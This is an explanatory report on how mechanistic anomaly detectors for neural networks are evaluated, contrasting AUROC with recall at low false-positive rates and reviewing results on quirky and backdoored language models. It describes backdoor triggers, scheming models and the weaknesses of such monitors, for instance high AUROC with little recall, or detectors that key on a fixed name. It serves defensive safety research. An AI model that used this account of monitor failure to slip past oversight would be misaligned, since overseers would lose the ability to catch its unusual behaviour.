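# AUROC and low false-positive-rate metrics in evaluating mechanistic anomaly detectors

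## What a mechanistic anomaly detector does and how its errors are counted

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) monitors a neural network for outputs produced by an unusual internal process, even when the outputs look normal. A detector compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on a set of trusted examples, and gives the new input an anomaly score. AI safety researchers study MAD because people cannot always judge a capable system by its outputs alone. Their papers mostly summarise a detector's performance with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Anyone who uses a detector, however, has to choose one cut-off score and accept the resulting false alarms.

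Paul Christiano set out the problem in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the wider problem of finding what a model has inferred internally when its output cannot be trusted.) In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Usually the system predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a few cases it predicts the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras, or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the predicted picture. Christiano proposed collecting cases in which the diamond really does stay put, finding the explanation for the model's prediction in those cases, and then checking whether each new prediction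 arises for the same "normal reason".

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for outliers in properties that can be measured from outside. Mark Xu, who developed MAD with Christiano, gave the example in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan of a factory that measures every widget and refuses to sell those more than a few standard deviations from the average. MAD looks for outliers in how the model handles an input, and a model may handle an unusual input in the usual way. For example, a model that has learned to add may apply its usual algorithm to numbers larger than any in its training, and Xu would not want a detector to flag this. Xu and Filan also discussed a model that checks the date before each action and behaves well only until day 50, when it would process even an ordinary request unusually.

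Erik Jenner acknowledges in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Christiano's group has been trying to construct one. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by building models in which they already know which outputs should count as anomalous.

### From trusted set to flag

Detection starts with the trusted set, the examples on which the model is believed to work normally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a defender who has only a trained network and this set, and knows nothing about how the network was trained. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output came from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. The defender has no labelled anomalies. Jenner points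 out that with them, this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem.

False alarms therefore depend heavily on what the trusted set contains. A detector can later flag any harmless variation that the set lacks, such as Xu's example of a model encountering the year 2024 for the first time. In the favourable case, where the trusted examples and all future examples come from the same distribution, a detector could flag every mechanism that never occurred among a million trusted examples, and Xu would expect it to raise a false alarm on roughly one normal example in a million.

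Next the detector needs features, which are a numerical record of what the model did on an input. The usual choice is activations, the numbers output by the units of a given layer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried these and several alternatives, including estimates of how much the answer would change if particular parts of the network were disabled. Keenan and colleagues avoid activations because an adversary can craft inputs whose activations look normal. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and check whether the loss (the training measure of error) on the new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. They treat a weak correlation as a sign of an unusual mechanism.

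The features then have to become a single anomaly score, where higher means more unusual. A simple and common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Write h(x) for the vector of activations at one layer on input x. From the n trusted examples one computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h(x_i)-\mu)(h(x_i)-\mu)^{\top}$$

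The score of a new input is its distance from the trusted mean, measured in units of the trusted data's own spread:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

Suppose two uncorrelated activations both have mean 0, but the first has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25. An input that moves only the first activation to 2 gets a score of 1, since trusted examples are often that far from the mean, while an input that moves only the second to 2 gets a score of 4. Euclidean distance would give both inputs a score of 2.

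The method is older than MAD. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied it to image classifiers, using a separate mean for each class and omitting the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking. In language models, a layer may have more activations than there are trusted examples, and then Σ has no inverse. One solution, which Johnston and colleagues also tried, is to measure the distance only along the directions in which the trusted data vary most. A network also has many layers, each with its own score, so the experimenter must pick a layer or combine the scores.

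Finally, the detector applies a threshold and flags every example that scores above it. Someone then acts on the flag. Johnston and colleagues have in mind discarding a suspicious training episode or investigating it further. In Xu's standard picture, someone instead takes the system offline and retrains it on the kind of case where it went wrong.

### Models built to have known anomalies

A quirky model is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to answer as accurately as it can when the prompt names one character, Alice, and to apply an unreliable rule when it names another, Bob. Mallen and colleagues introduced 12 datasets for training such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). A prompt might ask, for example, whether Bob thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The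 set-up is useful because Bob's rule often gives the right answer. When Bob's answer matches Alice's, the two cases can't be told apart from the output, though the model may have computed it differently. The detector's trusted set contains only Alice examples, and its task is to pick out the Bob examples from a mixture. The labels are reliable only if the fine-tuning worked. Johnston and colleagues left out several combinations of model and dataset because the model never learned to treat the two characters differently.

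A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, then does what an attacker trained it to do. In an example from Keenan and colleagues, an image classifier may answer "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard pattern that the attacker chose as the trigger. In language models, the trigger can be a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic. Researchers use backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test because they can be built even in very small models and make it easy to tell whether a detector works. He also expected the task to be far easier than inspecting a model for a hidden backdoor, since the detector receives the input that contains the trigger. Success on backdoors may not carry over to scheming models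 because, as Jenner notes, an attacker explicitly trains a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without such training.

### Online and offline detection

Detectors also differ in the data they can use. An online detector, such as the Mahalanobis detector above, has only the trusted set and must score each new example as it arrives. An offline detector also has the whole batch of unlabeled test examples, so it can use the tendency of anomalies of one type to resemble each other. Johnston and colleagues used an offline score called quantum entropy, which rescales the test activations by the covariance of the trusted data and then finds directions in which the test examples still vary more than the trusted examples do. A cluster of Bob examples will tend to increase the variance in some such direction.

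Johnston and colleagues use the online setting to represent high-stakes problems, where one wants to catch bad behaviour the first time it arises, and the offline setting to represent gradual improvement, where one collects bad cases as they occur and makes them rarer. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on the same line of work, notes that offline detection should help when there are many examples of each kind of anomaly. If nearly every anomaly is of a new kind, the batch contains little to learn from, so offline detection is not always easier than online detection. Bob has a single rule, so tests on quirky models probably overstate how well offline detectors work in general.

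Published uses of "offline" vary a little. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, an offline score comes from a detector that had access to easy normal and easy quirky examples in training, which is not the same as access to the test batch. Anyone comparing two "offline" results should check what data each detector had.

### Counting errors on ten examples

Suppose a detector has scored ten examples, and the evaluator knows that five are anomalous and five are normal. The table ranks them from highest score to lowest. In each row, the last three columns give the error rates for a threshold just below that row's score, so the detector flags every example with that score or higher.

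| Example | True kind | Anomaly score | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | anomalous | 9 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| B | normal | 8 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| C | anomalous | 7 | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| D | anomalous | 6 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| E | anomalous | 5 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| F | anomalous | 4 | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| G | normal | 4 | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| H | normal | 3 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
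| I | normal | 2 | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| J | normal | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Take a threshold of 5.5. The detector flags A, B, C and D.

- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of anomalous examples that the detector flags. It flags three of five, or 60%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal examples that it flags. It flags one of five (B), or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are anomalous: three of four, or 75%.
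- The base rate is the share of anomalies among all the examples, here five of ten, or 50%. It is a property of the data and does not move with the threshold.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false-positive rate is the fraction of normal examples that the detector flags, while precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are actually anomalous.

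The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Flach's *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis* (2007) describes how to draw it by hand, starting at the origin and going down the ranked list, with one step up for each anomalous example and one step right for each normal one. With five of each, every step has length 0.2. A moves the curve up to a recall of 0.2, and B moves it right to a false-positive rate of 0.2. C, D and E then raise recall to 0.8. F and G have the same score, so no threshold can separate them, and the curve moves diagonally to the point where the false-positive rate is 0.4 and recall is 1. H, I and J then move it right to a false-positive rate of 1.

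AUROC is the area under this curve. The strip from 0 to 0.2 on the horizontal axis has height 0.2 and contributes 0.04. The strip from 0.2 to 0.4, under the diagonal, has an average height of 0.9 and contributes 0.18. The strip from 0.4 to 1 has height 1 and contributes 0.60. The total is 0.82.

Hanley and McNeil showed in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) that the area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The table contains 25 pairs of one anomalous and one normal example. A outscores all five normal examples, and C, D and E each outscore four. F outscores three and ties with G, and a tie counts as half. The total is 5 + 12 + 3.5 = 20.5 pairs out of 25, or 0.82 again. A detector that scored at random would get about 0.5.

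If every normal example occurred ten times over, the base rate would fall from 50% to 9%. Recall and the false-positive rate at a threshold of 5.5 would stay the same, as would the whole ROC curve and the AUROC. Precision would fall from 75% to 23%, because the detector would flag ten normal examples along with its three anomalies. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the ROC curve on the grounds that it does not depend on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the curve can mislead people about a classifier's reliability when negatives far outnumber positives. Both papers describe the same property, and whether it helps depends on what one wants to know.

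A researcher who tries out a new feature or a new score wants to know whether it carries any signal about the anomalies at all. AUROC suits that purpose and spares the researcher from choosing a threshold, which is why Mallen and colleagues reported it. A deployer has to fix the threshold before the examples arrive, and so needs to know what happens in one row of the table. If the deployer of the toy detector could not afford to flag even one of the five normal examples, the threshold would have to be at 8 or higher, and the detector would catch one anomaly in five. Its AUROC would still be 0.82. The gap is not peculiar to toy data. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the plain Mahalanobis score separated photographs of house numbers from the ordinary objects that the classifier had learned, with an AUROC of 0.939. At a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 54.5% of them. (The paper lists this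 figure as a true negative rate, since it counts normal images as the positives.)

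## What AUROC establishes and what it leaves open

AUROC is recall averaged equally over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A deployer who can accept a false-positive rate of at most 1% will use only the first hundredth of that range. A high AUROC still limits how bad recall can be there, and a short calculation gives the exact limit.

### Why the area equals a probability

When the threshold is set at a normal example's score, recall is the share of anomalies that outscore that example, with ties counting half. Averaging this share over all normal examples gives the chance that a random anomaly outscores a random normal example. This average is also the area under the curve, because each normal example adds one step of equal width and the curve's height at that step is the recall. In the ten-example table above, the shares are 0.2 for B, 0.9 for G and 1 for each of H, I and J, which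 average 0.82.

If R(u) is the recall at false-positive rate u, then the AUROC, A, is

$$A = \int_0^1 R(u)\,du = P(\text{anomaly outscores normal}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives both readings, the second as an average of sensitivity (the medical name for recall). *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead writes AUROC as one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of a random anomaly. In the table, those rates are 0 for A, 0.2 for C, D and E, and 0.3 for F (because of the tie), which average 0.18.

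An AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of normal examples outscore an anomaly. A detector with this AUROC could score nearly all anomalies above every normal example and rank a few very low. Another with the same AUROC could score the same 1% of normal examples above every anomaly. The second detector would catch no anomalies if its false-positive rate had to stay below 1%.

### How much recall a given AUROC guarantees

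Choose a false-positive rate a and split the area there. To the left of a, the region is only a wide and recall cannot exceed 1, so it contributes at most a to the total. With a at 1%, that is at most 0.01 of AUROC. Recall also never falls as the threshold comes down, so nowhere to the left of a is it higher than R(a). To the right of a, the area is at most 1 − a. Therefore

$$A \le a\,R(a) + (1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(a) \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{a}$$

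When A is 1 − a or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so AUROC does not guarantee any recall. The table gives the guaranteed recall at four false-positive rates.

| AUROC | At 10% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 80% | nothing | nothing |
| 0.995 | 95% | 90% | 50% | nothing |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% | nothing |
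| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees nothing at 1%. An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees 90% recall at 1% but nothing at 0.1%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a test has 1,000 normal examples, of which eleven score higher than every anomaly and the other 989 score lower. The ROC curve stays at zero recall until the false-positive rate reaches 1.1%, then rises vertically to full recall. The AUROC is 0.989, but any threshold that allows at most ten false alarms, or 1%, catches no anomalies. For an AUROC of 0.999, the worst curve at 1% starts at a recall of about 90%, stays flat until just past 1%, and then jumps to 100%.

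A detector could produce something like this step if the test contained a small group of harmless examples of a kind missing from the trusted set, and these all scored higher than the real anomalies. AUROC doesn't rule out good performance either. The area to the right of a is at least (1 − a)R(a), so R(a) is at most A/(1 − a). An AUROC of 0.90 is therefore compatible with any recall from 0 to 91% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

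Real curves are usually better than the worst case. If the scores of normal and anomalous examples follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of 83% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 58% at 0.1%. But these figures depend heavily on the shape of the tails. If the normal scores are spread three times as widely as the anomalous ones, the same AUROC corresponds to a recall of 65% at 1% and only 3% at 0.1%. In the house-number test by Lee and colleagues, the detector had an AUROC of 0.939 and reached a recall of 54.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%. That is between the worst case for that AUROC, which is 0%, and the 71% that bell curves of equal width would have given.

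The guarantee also improves if the curve has no dips, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The worst such curve with an AUROC of 0.99 is a straight line from the origin to full recall at a false-positive rate of 2%, followed by a flat top. Recall is then 50% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 5% at 0.1%. Hand shows that one can always remove a dip by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends, but finding those thresholds requires labelled anomalies, which someone deploying an anomaly detector doesn't have. According to *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019), the measured curves of machine-learning classifiers quite commonly fall below the diagonal near a false-positive rate of 0 or 1. A classifier whose curve dips below the diagonal near 0 does worse than chance at the false-positive rates that matter most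 for deployment.

### What AUROC is good for

Hand rejects AUROC, but he first describes its merits. It is a single number, it requires no choice of threshold or other setting, and different researchers will get the same value from the same data. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate requires choosing the rate, and an author who chooses it after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the detector look best.

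AUROC also doesn't change with the base rate of anomalies, as long as each example's score stays fixed. This matters for mechanistic anomaly detection because nobody knows the base rate of real anomalies, and researchers often build test sets with about as many anomalies as normal examples. However, offline detectors may score the same example differently when the test batch contains fewer anomalies, which can change AUROC.

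Another advantage of AUROC is that it uses every test example. With 100 anomalies and 100 normal examples, it is based on 10,000 pairwise comparisons, and moving one normal example from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes it by at most 0.01. By contrast, recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends heavily on a few normal examples. Only one can be flagged, so the second-highest normal score sets the threshold. If one more normal example happened to get a very high score, recall could drop from 80% to 10%. A false-positive rate of 0.1% can't be measured on this test set, since the smallest rate above zero is 1%.

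AUROC is useful in early research. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for comparing models outside any particular deployment, because if we don't know how much harm each error would do, we have no reason to correct one ranking error before another. A feature with an AUROC of 0.75 and almost no recall at a 1% false-positive rate may still be worth combining with others.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 or lower can still carry useful signal. If half the anomalies score above every normal example and the other half below, AUROC is exactly 0.5, the value for random scores, yet the detector catches half of the anomalies with no false alarms. An AUROC of 0.2 shows a strong signal in the wrong direction. Hand notes that one can reverse the predictions of such a classifier, but a defender with only trusted data would not know to do so.

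### Other ways to summarise the scores

Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.80, which makes them useful for comparing alternatives to AUROC. In the first, normal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anomalous scores bunch towards 1. In the second, anomalous scores are spread evenly and normal scores bunch towards 0. They call the first "poor early retrieval" and the second "good early retrieval", because the two differ in how many anomalies appear among the very highest scores. The values below follow from the score distributions.

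| Measure | Poor early retrieval | Good early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 0.4% | 17.8% |
| Average recall from 0 to 1% FPR | 2.0% | 25.3% |
| Precision-recall area, equal numbers | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Precision-recall area, ten normal examples per anomaly | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| FPR at 95% recall (lower is better) | 53% | 81% |

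**Recall at a fixed false-positive rate** is the height of the curve at one point. It is the most direct measure for a deployer who knows how many false alarms are acceptable. It is subject to the noise described above, and it describes only one point, so results at 1% and at 5% are not comparable, and a detector may do well at 1% and badly at 0.1%. It makes sense to report it beside AUROC. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) does something similar for 14 detectors, giving false-positive and false-negative rates along with the area, because factories differ in which error is worse. If a second inspection will catch missed faults, the first should avoid scrapping good products, but a missed fault is more serious if the product goes straight to the customer.

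**Partial AUC** is the area under only part of the ROC curve. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed it for comparisons in which only some false-positive rates are of interest, and illustrated it with CT scans of the head, read with and without the patient's clinical history. She fixed the range of rates in advance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *A non parametric method for the comparison of partial areas*, similarly argue that nobody would use some cut-off points in practice because their error rates are unacceptable. They add that comparing whole areas is insensitive when two ROC curves cross.

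Partial AUC uses more of the data than a single point does, but its scale is awkward. As the manual for the statistics program MedCalc explains, the largest possible area between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.2 is 0.2, so raw values from ranges of different widths are not comparable. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average recall within it, as in the table. McClish's own standardisation instead rescales the area so that a random detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For a range from 0 to a, it is

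$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{partial area} - a^2/2}{a - a^2/2}\right)$$

On this scale, the two simulated classifiers score 0.51 and 0.62 for false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. A reader who mistook 0.62 for an ordinary AUROC would think the classifier weak, but it catches about a quarter of the anomalies at very low false-positive rates. In *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015) write that one reason researchers don't use partial areas more often is a perceived loss of statistical efficiency when the curves do not cross.

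**The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** is close to the average precision across thresholds set at each anomaly's score. A random detector gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so 0.23 is poor when half the examples are anomalies and very good when one in a thousand is. This makes a test-set AUPRC hard to apply to a deployment, where the base rate will usually be much lower. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that straight lines between points, though correct for ROC curves, are incorrect for precision-recall curves, and that some plotting software does not handle the difference.

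**FPR at 95% recall** is the share of normal examples flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. It suits a screening test in which a miss does great harm and a false alarm does little. It is a poor guide for someone who can tolerate few false alarms, because the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalies determine the threshold. In the table, it ranks the two classifiers in the opposite order from recall at 1% FPR. AUROC also limits how high this metric can be. If the AUROC is A and the FPR at 95% recall is F, then 5% of anomalies have at least a share F of normal examples above them, so 0.05 × F cannot exceed 1 − A. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore allows F to be as high as 20%.

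The name of this last measure can be confusing because some papers on out-of-distribution detection, including the one by Lee and colleagues, count normal examples as the positives. A "95% true-positive rate" then means that the detector accepts 95% of normal examples, which is a 5% false-positive rate as this report uses the term. Comparing such figures therefore requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

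### The dispute over precision-recall area

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall plots because precision falls sharply when normal examples become ten times as common, as in the earlier ten-example table, while the ROC curve stays the same. To see how much this matters in practice, they re-tested five programs that search for microRNA genes. One of their two test sets had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, so a random program would have an AUPRC of about 0.008. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, at 0.886, but its AUPRC was only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106, and it did better than RNAmicro at low false-positive rates. Several of these programs might have seemed satisfactory from the ROC plot alone, but all except MiRFinder had very low precision at every level of recall.

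McDermott and colleagues attack a broader claim, which they found in 424 papers: that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever the classes are imbalanced. In 167 of those papers there was no citation for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. Their main argument is mathematical. Write π for the base rate. With the threshold at the score of a random anomaly, the two areas are

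$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E[\text{FPR}], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{share of all examples flagged}}\right]$$

Dividing by the share flagged makes a false alarm near the top of the ranking count for more, because few examples score that high. Suppose F in the ten-example table scores slightly less than G instead of tying with it. Two normal examples then rank directly above anomalies, B above C and G above F. AUROC is 0.80, and swapping either pair raises it to 0.84. AUPRC is 0.79, and swapping B and C raises it to 0.85, while swapping G and F raises it only to 0.81. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which errors matter in use, and that imbalance alone doesn't determine it.

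They also warn about selecting models by AUPRC when the data has several subgroups. In a simulation with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, selecting by AUPRC improved results mainly for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Selecting by AUROC improved results for both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. An evaluator who pools several tasks with different shares of anomalies might run into the same problem.

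The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly consider how to assess a finished classifier, where precision is clearly useful. McDermott and colleagues mostly consider how to choose between models, and they reply that a misleadingly high AUROC is no objection if it ranks the models correctly. They still recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not at issue. A deployer who can tolerate very few false alarms also cares about the highest-scoring inputs, but can measure performance there more directly with recall at the tolerated false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on the test set's base rate. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, still makes the simpler claim that precision-recall curves and the area under them are particularly effective for imbalanced data.

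### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand argues that AUROC is an incoherent measure of how well a classifier will do in use, because it implicitly weighs false positives against false negatives differently for different classifiers. His objection is not about class imbalance.

His argument starts from a known pair of costs. Let c_M be the cost of missing an anomaly and c_F the cost of a false alarm. With base rate π, the expected loss per example at threshold t is

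$$c_M\,\pi\,(1-\text{recall}(t)) + c_F\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

The loss is lowest if one flags an example whenever its probability of being anomalous exceeds c_F/(c_F + c_M). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, this threshold is 1%. The costs are usually uncertain, so one would average the loss over a range of plausible costs, using the best threshold for each. Hand proves that AUROC amounts to such an average, with each threshold weighted by the number of examples that score there. The average loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − A).

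This weighting is a problem because it depends on the classifier. Suppose one detector gives 60% of examples a score that corresponds to a probability near 1%, and another gives only 10% of them such a score. Comparing the two by AUROC then treats a cost ratio near 99 to 1 as six times as likely for the first detector as for the second. But the cost of a missed anomaly does not depend on which detector missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

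His alternative, the H measure, applies the same distribution of costs to every classifier. The default is the symmetric Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks where the two costs are equal. He concedes that this default is arbitrary and advises people who know more about their costs to use their own distribution as well. The default would often be unsuitable for anomaly detection because it puts about 69% of the weight on cost ratios between 1:3 and 3:1, and only 0.03% on misses being more than 99 times as costly as false alarms. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

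Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that people always choose the best threshold. They think this too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. Suppose instead that one picks an example at random and uses its score as the threshold, regardless of the costs. Averaged evenly over all costs (adjusted for the base rate), the expected loss is then

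$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1-A}{2}$$

The same formula applies to every classifier, so the objection no longer holds. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one. Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's objection does not apply to the ranking interpretation, since the chance that an anomaly outscores a normal example means the same thing for every detector. They show that H is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and find its default distribution no better justified than a uniform one. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) likewise calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary.

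Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure*, argue that AUROC remains incoherent even without any mention of costs, as long as one flags every example whose probability of being anomalous exceeds some cut-off. They accept that AUROC is coherent for what they call screening, where one decides in advance to flag a certain proportion of all examples. But AUROC then treats every proportion as equally likely, from almost none of the examples to almost all of them, and they doubt that this is ever realistic. A referee pointed out to them that partial AUC can also be coherent or incoherent, depending on how one chooses the range and the threshold within it.

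Flach and colleagues are right that someone deploying an anomaly detector without labelled anomalies cannot find the best threshold. But choosing a threshold at random, as they assume, is unrealistic, since a deployer who can flag only 1% of examples would never choose a threshold that flags half of the normal ones. Hand and Anagnostopoulos add that averaging over thresholds is needed only while the proportion to be flagged is unknown. Once it is known, they recommend counting the errors at the corresponding threshold.

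## Choosing the normal and anomalous examples for the test

Counting a detector's errors at a threshold requires first deciding which examples are normal. A detector might flag 1% of easy, familiar inputs and 30% of hard ones, and each figure would be a correct false-positive rate for its set of inputs. In tests on quirky models, researchers made the normal examples less familiar from one round of experiments to the next, and the scores fell.

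### A test with new names and harder questions

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, separately on each quirky dataset. Every question has two possible answers, such as yes and no. Five of the datasets are arithmetic. Others ask about a city's population or hemisphere, science (SciQ), the sentiment of a review, or whether one sentence implies another (natural language inference, or NLI). Each question also has a difficulty rating. For example, an addition question is rated harder if the smaller of its two numbers is larger, and a question about a city is rated harder if the city is smaller.

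In place of Alice and Bob, the prompts use 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set and the test set share no questions, and they differ in other ways too:

| | Trusted set | Normal test examples | Anomalous test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 4 Alice-like | 12 other Alice-like | 12 Bob-like |
| Difficulty | easiest 25% | hardest 25% | hardest 25% |
| Model's rule | correct answer | correct answer | faulty rule |

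A normal test example therefore has an unfamiliar question, name and difficulty, and the detector should ignore these differences. An anomalous example is unfamiliar in the same ways, but the model also uses a different rule. AUROC on this test measures whether the change of rule raises the score beyond what the harmless changes already do. The false-positive rate would be the share of normal hard questions with new names that the detector flags, which could be far higher than the rate on easy questions with the trusted names.

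### What the detectors scored

The table gives the mean AUROC across datasets for the main detectors. The "same answer" results use only normal and anomalous examples where Alice and Bob agree on the answer, and the "different answer" results use only those where they disagree.

| Detector | Mistral: all | Same answer | Different answer | Llama: all | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
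| Offline: quantum entropy, activations | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Offline: likelihood ratio, activations | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.800 | – | – | – |
| Online: Mahalanobis, activations | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Online: local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Online: local outlier factor, attribution | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.730 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
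| Online: local outlier factor, probe shift | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Online: misconception probe | 0.642 | 0.629 | 0.639 | – | – | – |
| Online: prompt rephrasing | 0.506 | 0.482 | 0.478 | – | – | – |

The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted data around a new example with the density around its neighbours. Attribution features estimate how disabling parts of the network would affect its answer. Probe-shift features estimate how much disabling those parts would worsen the performance of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations.

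On average, the detectors did about as well on examples where the characters agree as on examples where they disagree, so they were not just detecting wrong answers.

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. The next table averages over the online detectors instead.

| Dataset | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
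| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On Llama, the methods averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.50, which is chance, on the other five. On the Population dataset, the same methods scored 0.909 on one model and 0.494 on the other.

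The choice of detector often mattered less than the choice of dataset. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on the same activations. Its correlation with attribution scores was lower, at 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed. Testing only on arithmetic would have suggested that almost all of the activation-based detectors worked.

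### Why the earlier scores were higher

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer on Alice's easy questions. For each question, they combined the probes' outputs into one vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so both groups in the test were harder than the questions used as the reference.

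The best versions of this detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 datasets. They were close to perfect on nearly all the datasets where the model had learned to treat the two characters very differently. EleutherAI's first update reports the same average, and an AUROC close to 0.99 on the strongly quirky datasets. Mallen and colleagues found no significant variation between the eight models they tried, but Johnston and colleagues later found large differences between two models.

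In these early tests, a detector could reach perfect accuracy just by detecting whether the name "Alice" was present. The detectors did not take the prompt as input, but the activations could contain the same information. A realistic trigger for bad behaviour would probably be much subtler than a single fixed name.

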